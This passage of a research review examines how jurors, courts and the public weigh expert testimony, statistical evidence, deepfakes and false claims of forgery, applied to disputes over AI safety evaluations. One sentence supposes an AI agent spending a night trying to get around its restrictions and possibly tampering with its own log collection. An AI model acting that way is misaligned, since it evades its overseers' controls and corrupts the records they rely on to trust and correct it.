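According to the Association for Psychological Science article, scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group. It did not help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or when a psychological test gave unreliable results. Critics of AI evaluations most often raise these two problems, and their usual worry is that a good score reflects something other than safety.

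An opposing expert can also make jurors more sensitive to the quality of research with the right presentation. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, this worked when the expert used a visual aid that took jurors through the flaws in the other side's study and explained why each one undermined the study's conclusion. Ordinary opposing testimony had failed to have this effect.

The best contrary evidence comes from *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), partly because its jurors deliberated. In the experiment, 192 students in 32 juries of six listened to a recorded civil trial about whether chemicals called PCBs had given a worker cancer. Each side's expert presented a study of rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, fees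 and how often they testified. For half the juries, a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after up to half an hour of discussion:

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | When rated | Strong expert | Weak expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and frequency only | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
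| Credentials, fees and frequency only | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Flaws in the study as well | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Flaws in the study as well | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Exposing the flaws had little visible effect on these averages until the jurors talked to one another. After that, they trusted the strong expert more and the weak expert much less, so they were telling the two apart rather than becoming more sceptical of experts in general. But only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The others chose the opposite verdict or ran out of time.

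Surprisingly, juries were more likely to reach the better verdict when members who already favoured it talked more during discussion about the experts' credentials and fees, relative to the experts' research. Salerno and her colleagues think these arguments won over jurors whom the science had not persuaded. An evaluator with a sound result may therefore also need good credentials, so that its supporters have a simple argument to make.

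This experiment does not show that jurors can tell a real flaw from an invented one, because the lawyers attacked an expert's method only when it was bad. A juror could have reached the right answer by distrusting whoever received that kind of criticism. In public disputes, people will also criticize the methods of good evaluations, and some of those criticisms will sound just as technical.

### Hired guns

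To study how jurors respond to testimony that is too difficult to follow, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a videotaped trial, also about PCBs, and varied the complexity of an expert's language and the strength of his credentials. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of this line of research, when the language is complex, jurors become less likely to notice scientific flaws and more likely to rely on the expert's credentials and pay.

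*Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three more experiments. The first varied an expert's fee and credentials, and the second varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified frequently. The third experiment varied the complexity of the testimony, and this effect was most likely to appear when the testimony was complex.

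An AI evaluator who works regularly for developers, charges high fees and reports on difficult technical tests fits this description closely. The best evaluator available may also have high fees and long experience. Jurors still have some reason to be suspicious. Experts tend to favour whoever hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* cites a survey in which federal judges and attorneys said the most frequent problem with expert testimony was experts becoming advocates for their side.

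One remedy is to blind experts, so that they don't know which side is asking for their opinion. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that blinded experts seemed much more credible to juries during deliberation, and that a blinded defence expert made a not-guilty verdict more likely in a criminal case. In an earlier mock malpractice trial, jurors also preferred the side with the blinded expert.

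Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, studied real jurors at a county courthouse. The key prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Jurors found him less credible, and were less likely to convict, if he admitted under cross-examination that his conclusion rested on subjective judgement or that he had seen information about the case that could have biased him. The researchers suggest that forensic scientists can protect themselves by adopting procedures that keep such information from them.

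That advice is good for the witness but less clearly good for the jury. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had concluded in 2016 that bite-mark comparison was far from accurate or repeatable, so jurors who gave the dentist less weight were probably right. Blinding removes one source of error but does not fix a bad method. The experiment also suggests that an admission like METR's, about its need for good relations with AI companies, may reduce an evaluator's credibility with readers who would never have thought of the problem. But the experiment compared volunteering a weakness with nobody mentioning it, not with having an opponent expose it, and an AI company's critics will raise the issue anyway.

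Another remedy is for the court to choose the expert. A Canadian experiment showed students videos of scientific testimony, either from experts hired by the two sides or from a single expert appointed by the court. Students who saw the court's expert understood the science somewhat better and may have concentrated on it more, but they still paid a lot of attention to the expert's manner. A court-appointed expert who replaces the other two also has no rival to catch a mistake. Some courts in Australia and Canada keep both experts but make them write a joint report, without their lawyers, on where they agree and disagree, and then testify together about the disagreements. Kovera describes three studies of this practice but gives no results because the analysis was still under way.

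### Error rates and likelihood ratios

Forensic science comes closest to the calculations in the previous section, because its experts sometimes give jurors the numbers. Researchers can ask people for the odds of guilt before and after hearing an expert, then divide the second by the first to find the likelihood ratio those people effectively used. In *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, Thompson et al. say people overvalue evidence if they change their estimate more than Bayes' rule requires, and undervalue it if they change it less.

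People have trouble with large ratios. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes mock jurors who found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, although the second is more than a thousand times as strong. How much this mistake matters depends on what else the jurors know. If the defendant is one of 1,000 equally likely suspects, the smaller ratio should make a juror 31% sure of guilt and the larger one 99.8% sure. If the other evidence already makes guilt 50% likely, both ratios should make the juror more than 99% sure, so the mistake makes little difference.

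The way the evidence is presented may be part of the problem. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, point out that most earlier experiments never told participants what a likelihood ratio means. In *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios*, 738 people responded better to differences in the strength of evidence when they learned how well the experts perform and how often they err than when they received a likelihood ratio.

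In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, 897 people read about a case that depended on either a fingerprint match or a newer technique for matching voices. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that learning about error rates made jurors think fingerprints less reliable, and that this information seems to matter most for methods people already trust. This looks like discernment, because someone who believes a test never fails should lose more confidence on learning that it does than someone who already had doubts.

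Researchers disagree about how closely jurors follow Bayes' rule. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* describes earlier findings that jurors make systematic errors with numbers, and that these errors grow as evidence accumulates. It also cites critics who attribute some of those findings to the studies' methods, and who found that people in criminal cases updated their beliefs much as the rule requires.

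AI evaluators should report how many unsafe systems their test caught, how many it passed, and how many safe systems it failed. Few could do so today. A fingerprint laboratory can test its examiners on prints whose owners it knows, but nobody has a large collection of powerful AI systems already known to be safe or dangerous.

### Credentials, charm and good explanations

People who can't judge a method have to rely on other cues, such as the expert's experience or confidence. In research by Nicholas Schweitzer that the National Institute of Justice describes, a forensic scientist's experience influenced jurors more than whether anyone had validated the method. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that jurors gave the highest credibility ratings to moderately confident experts, which is encouraging for AI safety evaluators who express some uncertainty.

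*Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) varied both the quality of an expert's evidence and the expert's likeability. In the first study, 218 Americans sentenced a convicted murderer after reading a psychologist's prediction that he would be violent again. The psychologist was either an experienced specialist who had interviewed the prisoner for 15 hours and used a validated method, or an inexperienced non-specialist who had spoken to him for 30 minutes. Each was either pleasant or arrogant. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the specialist's persuasiveness at 85 when pleasant and 73 when arrogant, and the non-specialist's at 63 when pleasant and 48 when arrogant. Quality mattered more than likeability. A second study suggested that being unlikeable makes experts less persuasive, but that being more likeable than average helps them little.

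These jurors did much better than Levett and Kovera's, probably because the testimony spelled out all the expert's strengths and weaknesses, so nobody had to spot a missing control group. In an earlier experiment of Martire's that used a similar list of facts, people could also tell good experts from bad ones, and were influenced most by the expert's track record, impartiality and agreement with other experts. So people can weigh signs of quality when somebody sets them out, which few AI evaluation reports do.

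In the largest recent study, *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), 1,853 mock jurors across three experiments read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. The experiments varied whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, had handled the evidence personally, and was a man or a woman. None of these consistently affected verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying the jurors found the explanation. Causation may partly run the other way, since a juror who already thinks the defendant guilty may be easier to satisfy.

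If the finding is right, a clear explanation can persuade readers to believe a sound report even if its author is obscure. But when fabrication is easy, a forged report can persuade them the same way, because an explanation can be satisfying without being true.

### Better ratings, unchanged verdicts

In several of these studies, people rated better evidence more highly but did not act on the difference. None of the quality cues that Wiechert and colleagues varied had a clear effect on judgements of guilt, which averaged between 45 and 50 out of 100 in every group. Although the research always favoured the suspect, participants who trusted it more were no less likely to think the suspect guilty. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants could tell stronger testimony from weaker, but their verdicts did not differ in proportion. *Differences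 in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) found that an expert's level of knowledge had statistically detectable effects, but these were of little use in predicting jurors' decisions.

Some of these null results are weaker than they look. Younan and Martire report no significant effect of evidence quality on sentences. But in their first study, with the pleasant and arrogant versions combined, about 39% of those who read the better evidence chose death, against 25% of those who read the worse. That difference is in the expected direction, and groups of about 55 people are small for measuring a yes-or-no choice. Wiechert's participants may have ignored the research. No group saw a case without it, so the experiment can't show whether the research affected anyone's view of the suspect.

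Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people only whether they trust a report, because a higher rating may not change how people vote, buy or regulate.

### From the jury room to a public dispute

If a developer's evaluator reports that a safeguard works and a university researcher replies that the test was poor, the experiments suggest that many readers will trust both less, whether or not the critic is right. A company could exploit this by finding someone with a title to dispute a sound but damaging report. A critic with a real objection would do best to show readers the flaw step by step and give them a chance to discuss it.

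The design of these experiments limits how much confidence the predictions deserve. Most used short written cases, and few let jurors deliberate, which is when the benefit of good cross-examination appeared. Several relied on students, although Younan and Martire cite evidence that students and other adults make similar decisions as mock jurors. Mock verdicts also have no real consequences, and *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* suggests that this may make people readier to convict. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) found that people rated experts on a bullet-matching algorithm as highly credible and reliable in every condition, which left little room for differences to show. Finally, the jurors in these experiments had no reason to suspect that the expert's report was forged, a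 problem that real courts now have to deal with.

Unlike the public, jurors also have to reach a verdict, so even those who distrust both experts must weigh whatever evidence is left. A newspaper reader can decide that nobody knows anything and stop reading. This makes general scepticism easier for the public, so the experiments may understate it.

Jurors hear both sides, one after the other and at similar length. Members of the public may see the evaluator's report without the reply, or only a hostile post about the report. Some would then trust the report too much and others too little, yet their average level of trust could look reasonable. A legislative hearing is more like a trial, but nobody has to call an opposing witness.

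A judge also tells jurors how to treat experts. *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) quotes a typical American instruction: "You do not have to accept this witness' testimony." Jurors must then consider the expert's qualifications and how the expert reached the conclusion. Lawyers can ask the judge to dismiss potential jurors whose minds are made up. Nobody instructs or screens the readers of an AI safety report, many of whom already have a firm opinion of the company.

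The public has one advantage over jurors, who usually meet an expert only once. An AI evaluator publishes repeatedly, so readers can check which of its past warnings and assurances held up. Track record was among the strongest influences on people in Martire's earlier experiment. An evaluator could build a track record quickly by predicting things readers can soon check, such as how often a safeguard will fail in its first month of use.

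## How courts handle evidence that may be forged

Courts dealt with forged wills and signatures long before computers existed. In American federal courts, whoever offers a document, photograph or recording (the proponent) must first authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine. A judge who thinks a recording is 30% likely to be genuine should still let the jury hear it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine.

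Courts often need only one witness to authenticate evidence. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute over a settlement, the defendant said that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected this and other recent cases for its May meeting. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, said that this standard is too low for deepfakes, which can fool people who know the speaker well.

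Once the judge admits an item, the jurors decide how much weight to give it, and they may still conclude that it is fake. Authentication does not show that the contents are true. A safety report that a company bought from a compliant auditor would be easy to authenticate, because the auditor did write it. An expert's findings must pass a separate, stricter test under Rule 702, which requires the party offering them to show that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable.

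### The fake witness in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted videos that seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that in one of them, Exhibit 6C, the voice was disjointed and monotone and the face was fuzzy. The witness also twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds.

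The judge could compare 6C and a similar video, 6A, with Exhibit 36, an authentic video of Haas. The accent, pauses, gestures and choice of words were very different, and in the suspect videos the mouth did not match the speech. According to the file data, an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. A doorbell-camera photograph also showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

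Kolakowski found that exhibits 6A and 6C were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case, partly to deter others. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

Capra called this "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The case shows that a judge can catch a clumsy forgery when there is genuine footage for comparison, but the same judge might have missed a good one. A forged safety report would be harder to catch by inspection because it has no voice or face to examine.

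### Genuine recordings that someone calls fake

Courts more often face the opposite problem, a party who says that damaging footage is fake. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a Las Vegas casino after a scuffle with its guards claimed that someone had used deepfake technology to make him appear to say things he hadn't said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage that he said could not occur naturally. The claim took him very little effort to make, but to answer it, the police submitted a sworn statement about their body cameras and the casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration, and rejected the claim.

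Most courts give little weight to unsupported claims that evidence is forged. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* draws that conclusion from a survey of federal judges. Canadian courts seem to agree. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes an Ontario case in which the judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police footage.

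New York's highest court took a different view in February 2026. *Matter of M.S.* concerned videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled. It gave no weight to the match between the furniture on screen and the real room, because forgers often alter only part of a real video.

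The majority was right about the furniture, at least for a forger with access to footage of the room, because it would match whether the video was genuine or altered. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But technical skill is common, so by itself it is weak evidence of forgery. In dissent, Judge Singas objected that the ruling would require an expert "whenever a litigant cries 'deepfake'". Judge Troutman asked how a proponent could disprove such an accusation if circumstantial evidence no longer counted. If the videos were genuine, the court threw out strong evidence of a serious crime.

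Judges also have ways to stop lawyers from spreading general doubt. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a verdict in the defendant's favour because the defendant's lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges don't always use these controls. An Iowa court let a defendant argue at trial, with no evidence, that a video of him was a deepfake. But nobody has similar control over what a company's supporters post about a leaked safety report.

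### Stronger screening or more sceptical jurors

Several legal scholars want judges to screen suspected fakes more strictly. Judges can already exclude evidence if its potential to prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would admit a suspected fake only if the party offering it shows that its value outweighs the prejudice. Rebecca Delfino would have the judge first decide whether an item is more likely than not authentic, and John LaMonaca would require corroboration. These scholars worry mainly that jurors find recordings compelling and have trouble disregarding one even after they learn it is false.

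Riana Pfefferkorn, by contrast, argued in 2020 that the procedures courts had developed for earlier kinds of manipulated evidence would also work for deepfakes. Cheng (2026) supports this view in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, arguing that people's trust in any kind of evidence depends on how common they think forgeries are and adjusts as technology changes. A printed letterhead was once harder to forge than a handwritten note but is now easier. If fake videos become common, jurors will trust videos less and pay more attention to who is presenting them.

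Cheng finds a precedent in early photography. A century ago judges distrusted photographs, and some feared that pictures would take over the jury's role. They therefore treated a photograph like a diagram, as an illustration of a witness's testimony, and the witness had to swear that it fairly showed what they had seen. This rule didn't work for surveillance cameras, which recorded events that nobody had watched. Courts then began to admit footage if there was proof that the process that produced it was reliable, an approach lawyers call the silent witness theory. Cheng argues that if fakes become undetectable, courts can go back to relying on the witness.

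That would work for a recorded meeting, because someone who was in the room can testify. It would work less well for much of the evidence about AI systems. If an AI agent spends a night trying to get around its restrictions, the log may be the only record of what it did. As with surveillance camera footage, an engineer can testify about how the company collects its logs but not about the events themselves, and the agent may have been able to tamper with the collection process.

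Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, start from the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing to make and nobody can tell them from genuine recordings. They fault existing proposals for assuming that a fake will always have some hidden flaw. They still expect courts to manage, as courts already do with spoken testimony, which anyone can falsify. Each side challenges the other's evidence, and jurors learn where a recording came from and who stood to gain from it. They also predict that jurors will get better at judging recordings.

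This prediction may be too hopeful, because opposing experts tended to make mock jurors doubt good and bad research alike. Capra similarly objects to Cheng that if jurors simply learn to trust videos less, they will discount genuine ones along with fakes. He adds that this general scepticism may come only after a long period in which fakes deceive jurors. Cheng's proposal would help jurors tell genuine recordings from fakes only if the witness behind a recording is a good guide to whether it is genuine, and in *Burnley* an honest witness could have been fooled.

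Cheng is more worried that jurors may be too divided to agree on which sources to trust, a problem that no rule of evidence can solve. Without that agreement, he argues, they will not be able to agree on the facts either. Disputes over AI evaluators could easily run into the same problem, since critics already attack some evaluators for their associations rather than their methods.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

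The Advisory Committee's working draft, Rule 901(c), is a compromise between these positions. The party who calls an item a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. If that party does so, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a former employee sues an AI company and offers a recording in which an executive admits that a safety test failed. Today, testimony from a colleague who recognises the voice would probably be enough to get the recording before the jury. Under the draft, the company might trigger an inquiry by showing that the employee could not produce the original file and that the timestamps were inconsistent, but not just by saying that voices are easy to clone. If it did, the employee would need more than the colleague's testimony.

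The first step would discourage false claims of forgery, but it also favours skilled forgers, because their victims can find less evidence that the item is fake. The circumstances surrounding the item may still reveal the forgery. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reviews eight warning signs that Capra has proposed listing in the committee's note, and finds that a person could see or hear at most two of them in the item itself. The rest concern such things as missing file data and gaps in the record of who held the item.

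The draft also covers only generative AI. If someone used an ordinary editor to change a failure rate in a genuine safety report from 12% to 2%, the altered report would only have to meet the old, lower standard. Capra defends the narrow scope by arguing that detection tools catch other fakes more easily, but no tool can find a changed digit without the original report or the test results behind it.

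After its meeting on 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that the proposed amendment was not warranted for now, because courts had seen so few deepfakes. It decided to keep refining the draft so that it would be ready if needed. It also held back Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability test to AI output offered without an expert witness. Such output could include a safety score that one AI system gave another. The committee put off both questions until the autumn, when it could consult technical experts.

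The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI-made images to exist in future, and Meta's Devin Norder said people cannot distinguish the newest fakes from authentic material. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Capra had calculated that a draft published for comment in May 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a draft published in spring 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

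### The forgeries nobody caught

The committee's main evidence that deepfakes are rare is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In January 2026 it asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether anyone had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording before them as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6%) said yes, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) also reported. Most of those 15 had seen it only once, but a majority of all respondents still favoured a rule.

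The survey counted accusations of forgery, some of which were probably false, and it missed any fakes that nobody questioned. Nobody knows what share of forgeries courts catch. If they had exposed ten, there could have been about 11 if they catch nine in ten, or 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred. The forgeries they catch are also likely to be the least convincing. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article on a weakness in the evidence rules, which assume that judges and jurors can tell real recordings from synthetic ones, or at least recognise when they cannot.

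In one case mentioned in the survey, according to Brinsa, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment in a federal court in Texas. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came to light in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The record of the dismissed case contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic, so a search for such rulings would have missed the case.

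The low number of known forgeries is therefore weak evidence that courts are good at detecting them. There is better reason to think that courts deter some forgeries, because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution and the *Mendones* plaintiffs lost their entire case. Courts can also order people to hand over evidence, including their devices. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article Capra included in his memo, says that the most dependable check is to examine the phone or computer a file came from. A genuine photograph is stored with thousands of others that have consistent dates and system records, which are much harder to fake than a single image.

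A court assessing a disputed AI safety report could use the same power to order the company to produce its logs and the evaluator to explain under oath what it had left out. Companies would object that the material was confidential, but Grimm and Grossman argue that trade secrets seldom justify withholding AI evidence from the opposing side, and that judges should allow access under an order limiting who may see it. A legislature can also subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath, and an insurer can refuse cover until it has seen the records, but ordinary readers can't do any of these things.

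Courts are most like ordinary readers when they must act quickly on one side's evidence. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, create a threatening message and take it to any courthouse to request a restraining order. He said judges would sign the order "every single time". He could at least contest it at a later hearing.

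## Experiments on fakes, warnings and false cries of forgery

In a 2019 article, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court and notes that a claim of forgery can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges.

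### Crying "fake" after a scandal

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported the first experimental test. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant watched a short video or read a transcript of an offensive or embarrassing remark that a former politician really had made. The researchers removed most signs of which news organisation the story came from.

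They then invented replies for the politicians. In one, the politician called the story false and said that nobody can know what is true because there is so much misinformation. The researchers call this strategy informational uncertainty. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty, which they call oppositional rallying. A control group saw no reply.

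Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician relative to silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

| Reply | Date | After a transcript | After a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | February 2021 | +0.19 | no clear effect |
| Informational uncertainty | November 2022 | +0.24 | no clear effect |
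| Oppositional rallying | February 2021 | +0.15 | no clear effect |
| Oppositional rallying | November 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a transcript without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read it with a reply falsely claiming misinformation. Even supporters of the opposing party viewed the politician more favourably after reading the false claim.

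The evidence on belief is weaker than the evidence on support. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on whether people believed the story, perhaps because the question was ambiguous. The last one asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% believed so, compared with 36% of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who saw the attack on opponents. So more than half of the participants who saw no reply were unconvinced, even though the story was true.

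A drop from 44% to 36% could be reasonable. If these percentages were one reader's confidence in the story, the drop would imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.72, which would be right if innocent politicians always denied such stories and guilty ones denied them 72% of the time.

It is also unclear how much a claim of misinformation adds to a plain denial. In one experiment, belief in the story was 0.33 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, and 0.25 lower after a plain denial. The difference in support between the two kinds of denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the liar's dividend may therefore come from denying the story, whether or not the denial mentions misinformation. Schiff and colleagues add that plain denials may have become more convincing now that people expect misinformation, but their experiments could not test this.

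Fact-checking seemed to help. In one experiment, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when a fact-check then rejected the politician's claim. This is only mildly encouraging, because the original gain was small and of borderline significance. False claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but that trust was already low, at 23% to 33% in the control groups.

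### Has video lost its protection?

These experiments ended before convincing video generators were widely available. Even so, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. This growing awareness may be why attacking opponents began to work against video, but the later experiment also came just after a national election and used a different survey company. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that such false claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

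A German experiment from early 2024 supports the same conclusion. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. The deepfake claim raised ratings of one politician's leadership from 2.97 to 4.39 on a seven-point scale, and of the other's from 3.01 to 4.07. It also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

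This doesn't contradict the earlier results for video, because nobody in the German experiment saw a politician stay silent. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so almost any other reply should look better. Viewers in the apology group rated one politician's video at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, even though the politician had admitted everything. Most participants were students who did not know the politicians, so voters might have reacted differently.

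Third parties can also falsely claim that a video is fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine speech by the European commissioner Frans Timmermans about climate policy. Some also read a fake fact-check claiming either that the speech contained errors or that the climate lobby had used AI to fabricate Timmermans's words. Both versions made the speech less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, the average rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of errors and 3.78 after the claim of a deepfake. Neither version changed people's support for the policy.

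The accusation of forgery did about as much damage as the accusation of error, even though people found forgery harder to believe. Someone who wants to discredit a sound AI evaluation therefore has reason to allege error instead, because that charge is easier to defend and does not require explaining who forged the report.

The damage was also greatest among people who thought climate change was urgent, who were the most likely to agree with the speech. Party loyalty can instead make people doubt footage that hurts their own side. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake if it showed a leading member of their own party in a scandal. An AI company's admirers may be similarly quick to suspect that a damaging recording of its chief executive is fake.

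### Telling fakes from genuine videos

The newest evidence suggests that people can't check whether a recording is real by looking at it, which makes false accusations of forgery matter more. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 synthetic ones with seven recent video generators. They mixed some of these with clips from two earlier collections and asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to each label 30 silent, five-second clips as real or fake.

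The gap in the table is the measure of discernment used earlier for safety reports.

| Clips | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier collection of manipulated faces | 75.5% | 25.5% | 50 points |
| New collection, all seven generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 29 points |
| New collection, hardest generator only | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1 point |

The fakes that were hardest to spot came from a free program that animated the first frame of a real video, taking about three minutes per clip on a specialised chip. People believed these fakes about as often as genuine footage. Detection software did little better on the new collection overall. Given one real and one fake clip, the best existing detector would rate the fake as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining it on newer fakes helped against some generators but not others.

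Better fakes did not reduce belief in genuine clips here, but the experiment could hardly have shown such an effect. Every volunteer saw all three collections shuffled together, so if the new fakes made volunteers more suspicious, that would have affected how they judged the older clips too. Volunteers also knew they were looking for fakes and may have expected about half the clips to be fake. They rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones.

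People are worse at spotting fakes when they are not looking for them. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Utah Valley University with 632 Americans. Participants said how they would vote on an invented housing measure, watched a video arguing for or against it, and answered again. They were then told that the video might be a deepfake. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real, and the rest were unsure.

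The headline figure is 16.4%, but the report's other figures are more revealing. Across all participants, 19.3% of guesses were "deepfake" and 56.5% were "real". If half the participants saw a genuine video, as random assignment should roughly ensure, about 22% of them called it a deepfake and 54% called it real. People were therefore slightly more suspicious of the genuine videos than of the fakes and, with a gap of about minus four points, showed no discernment.

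According to TechBuzz News (2026), the team made its deepfakes over a weekend on a student's old laptop, using free and cheap software. Two researchers recited the same script, and the software replaced one's face and voice with the other's. Viewers knew neither researcher, and the arguments were ordinary, so the content contained no clues that it was fake. A fake of a famous person saying something shocking would give viewers more clues.

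Familiarity with deepfakes did not help participants judge the videos. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes were correct 40.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who were not at all familiar. Confidence also seems to have been unrelated to accuracy. Among people who were very or extremely confident about a synthetic video, 58% were wrong and 16% were right, almost exactly the same as everyone else. These figures do not seem to support the report's warning that the most confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong.

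### Fakes that work on people who doubt them

The Utah participants changed their minds about as much after a deepfake as after a real video. Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influence voters just as effectively, but their measure ignored the direction of the change. A participant who switched from "yes" to "no" counted the same as one who switched from "no" to "yes", whichever side the video argued for. Some of the change might therefore not have been persuasion.

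Recognising a fake doesn't fully protect its target either. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate politician giving an extremist speech about immigration. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine ones, yet their opinions of the politicians fell. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politicians beforehand, and it had mostly worn off by the end of the week.

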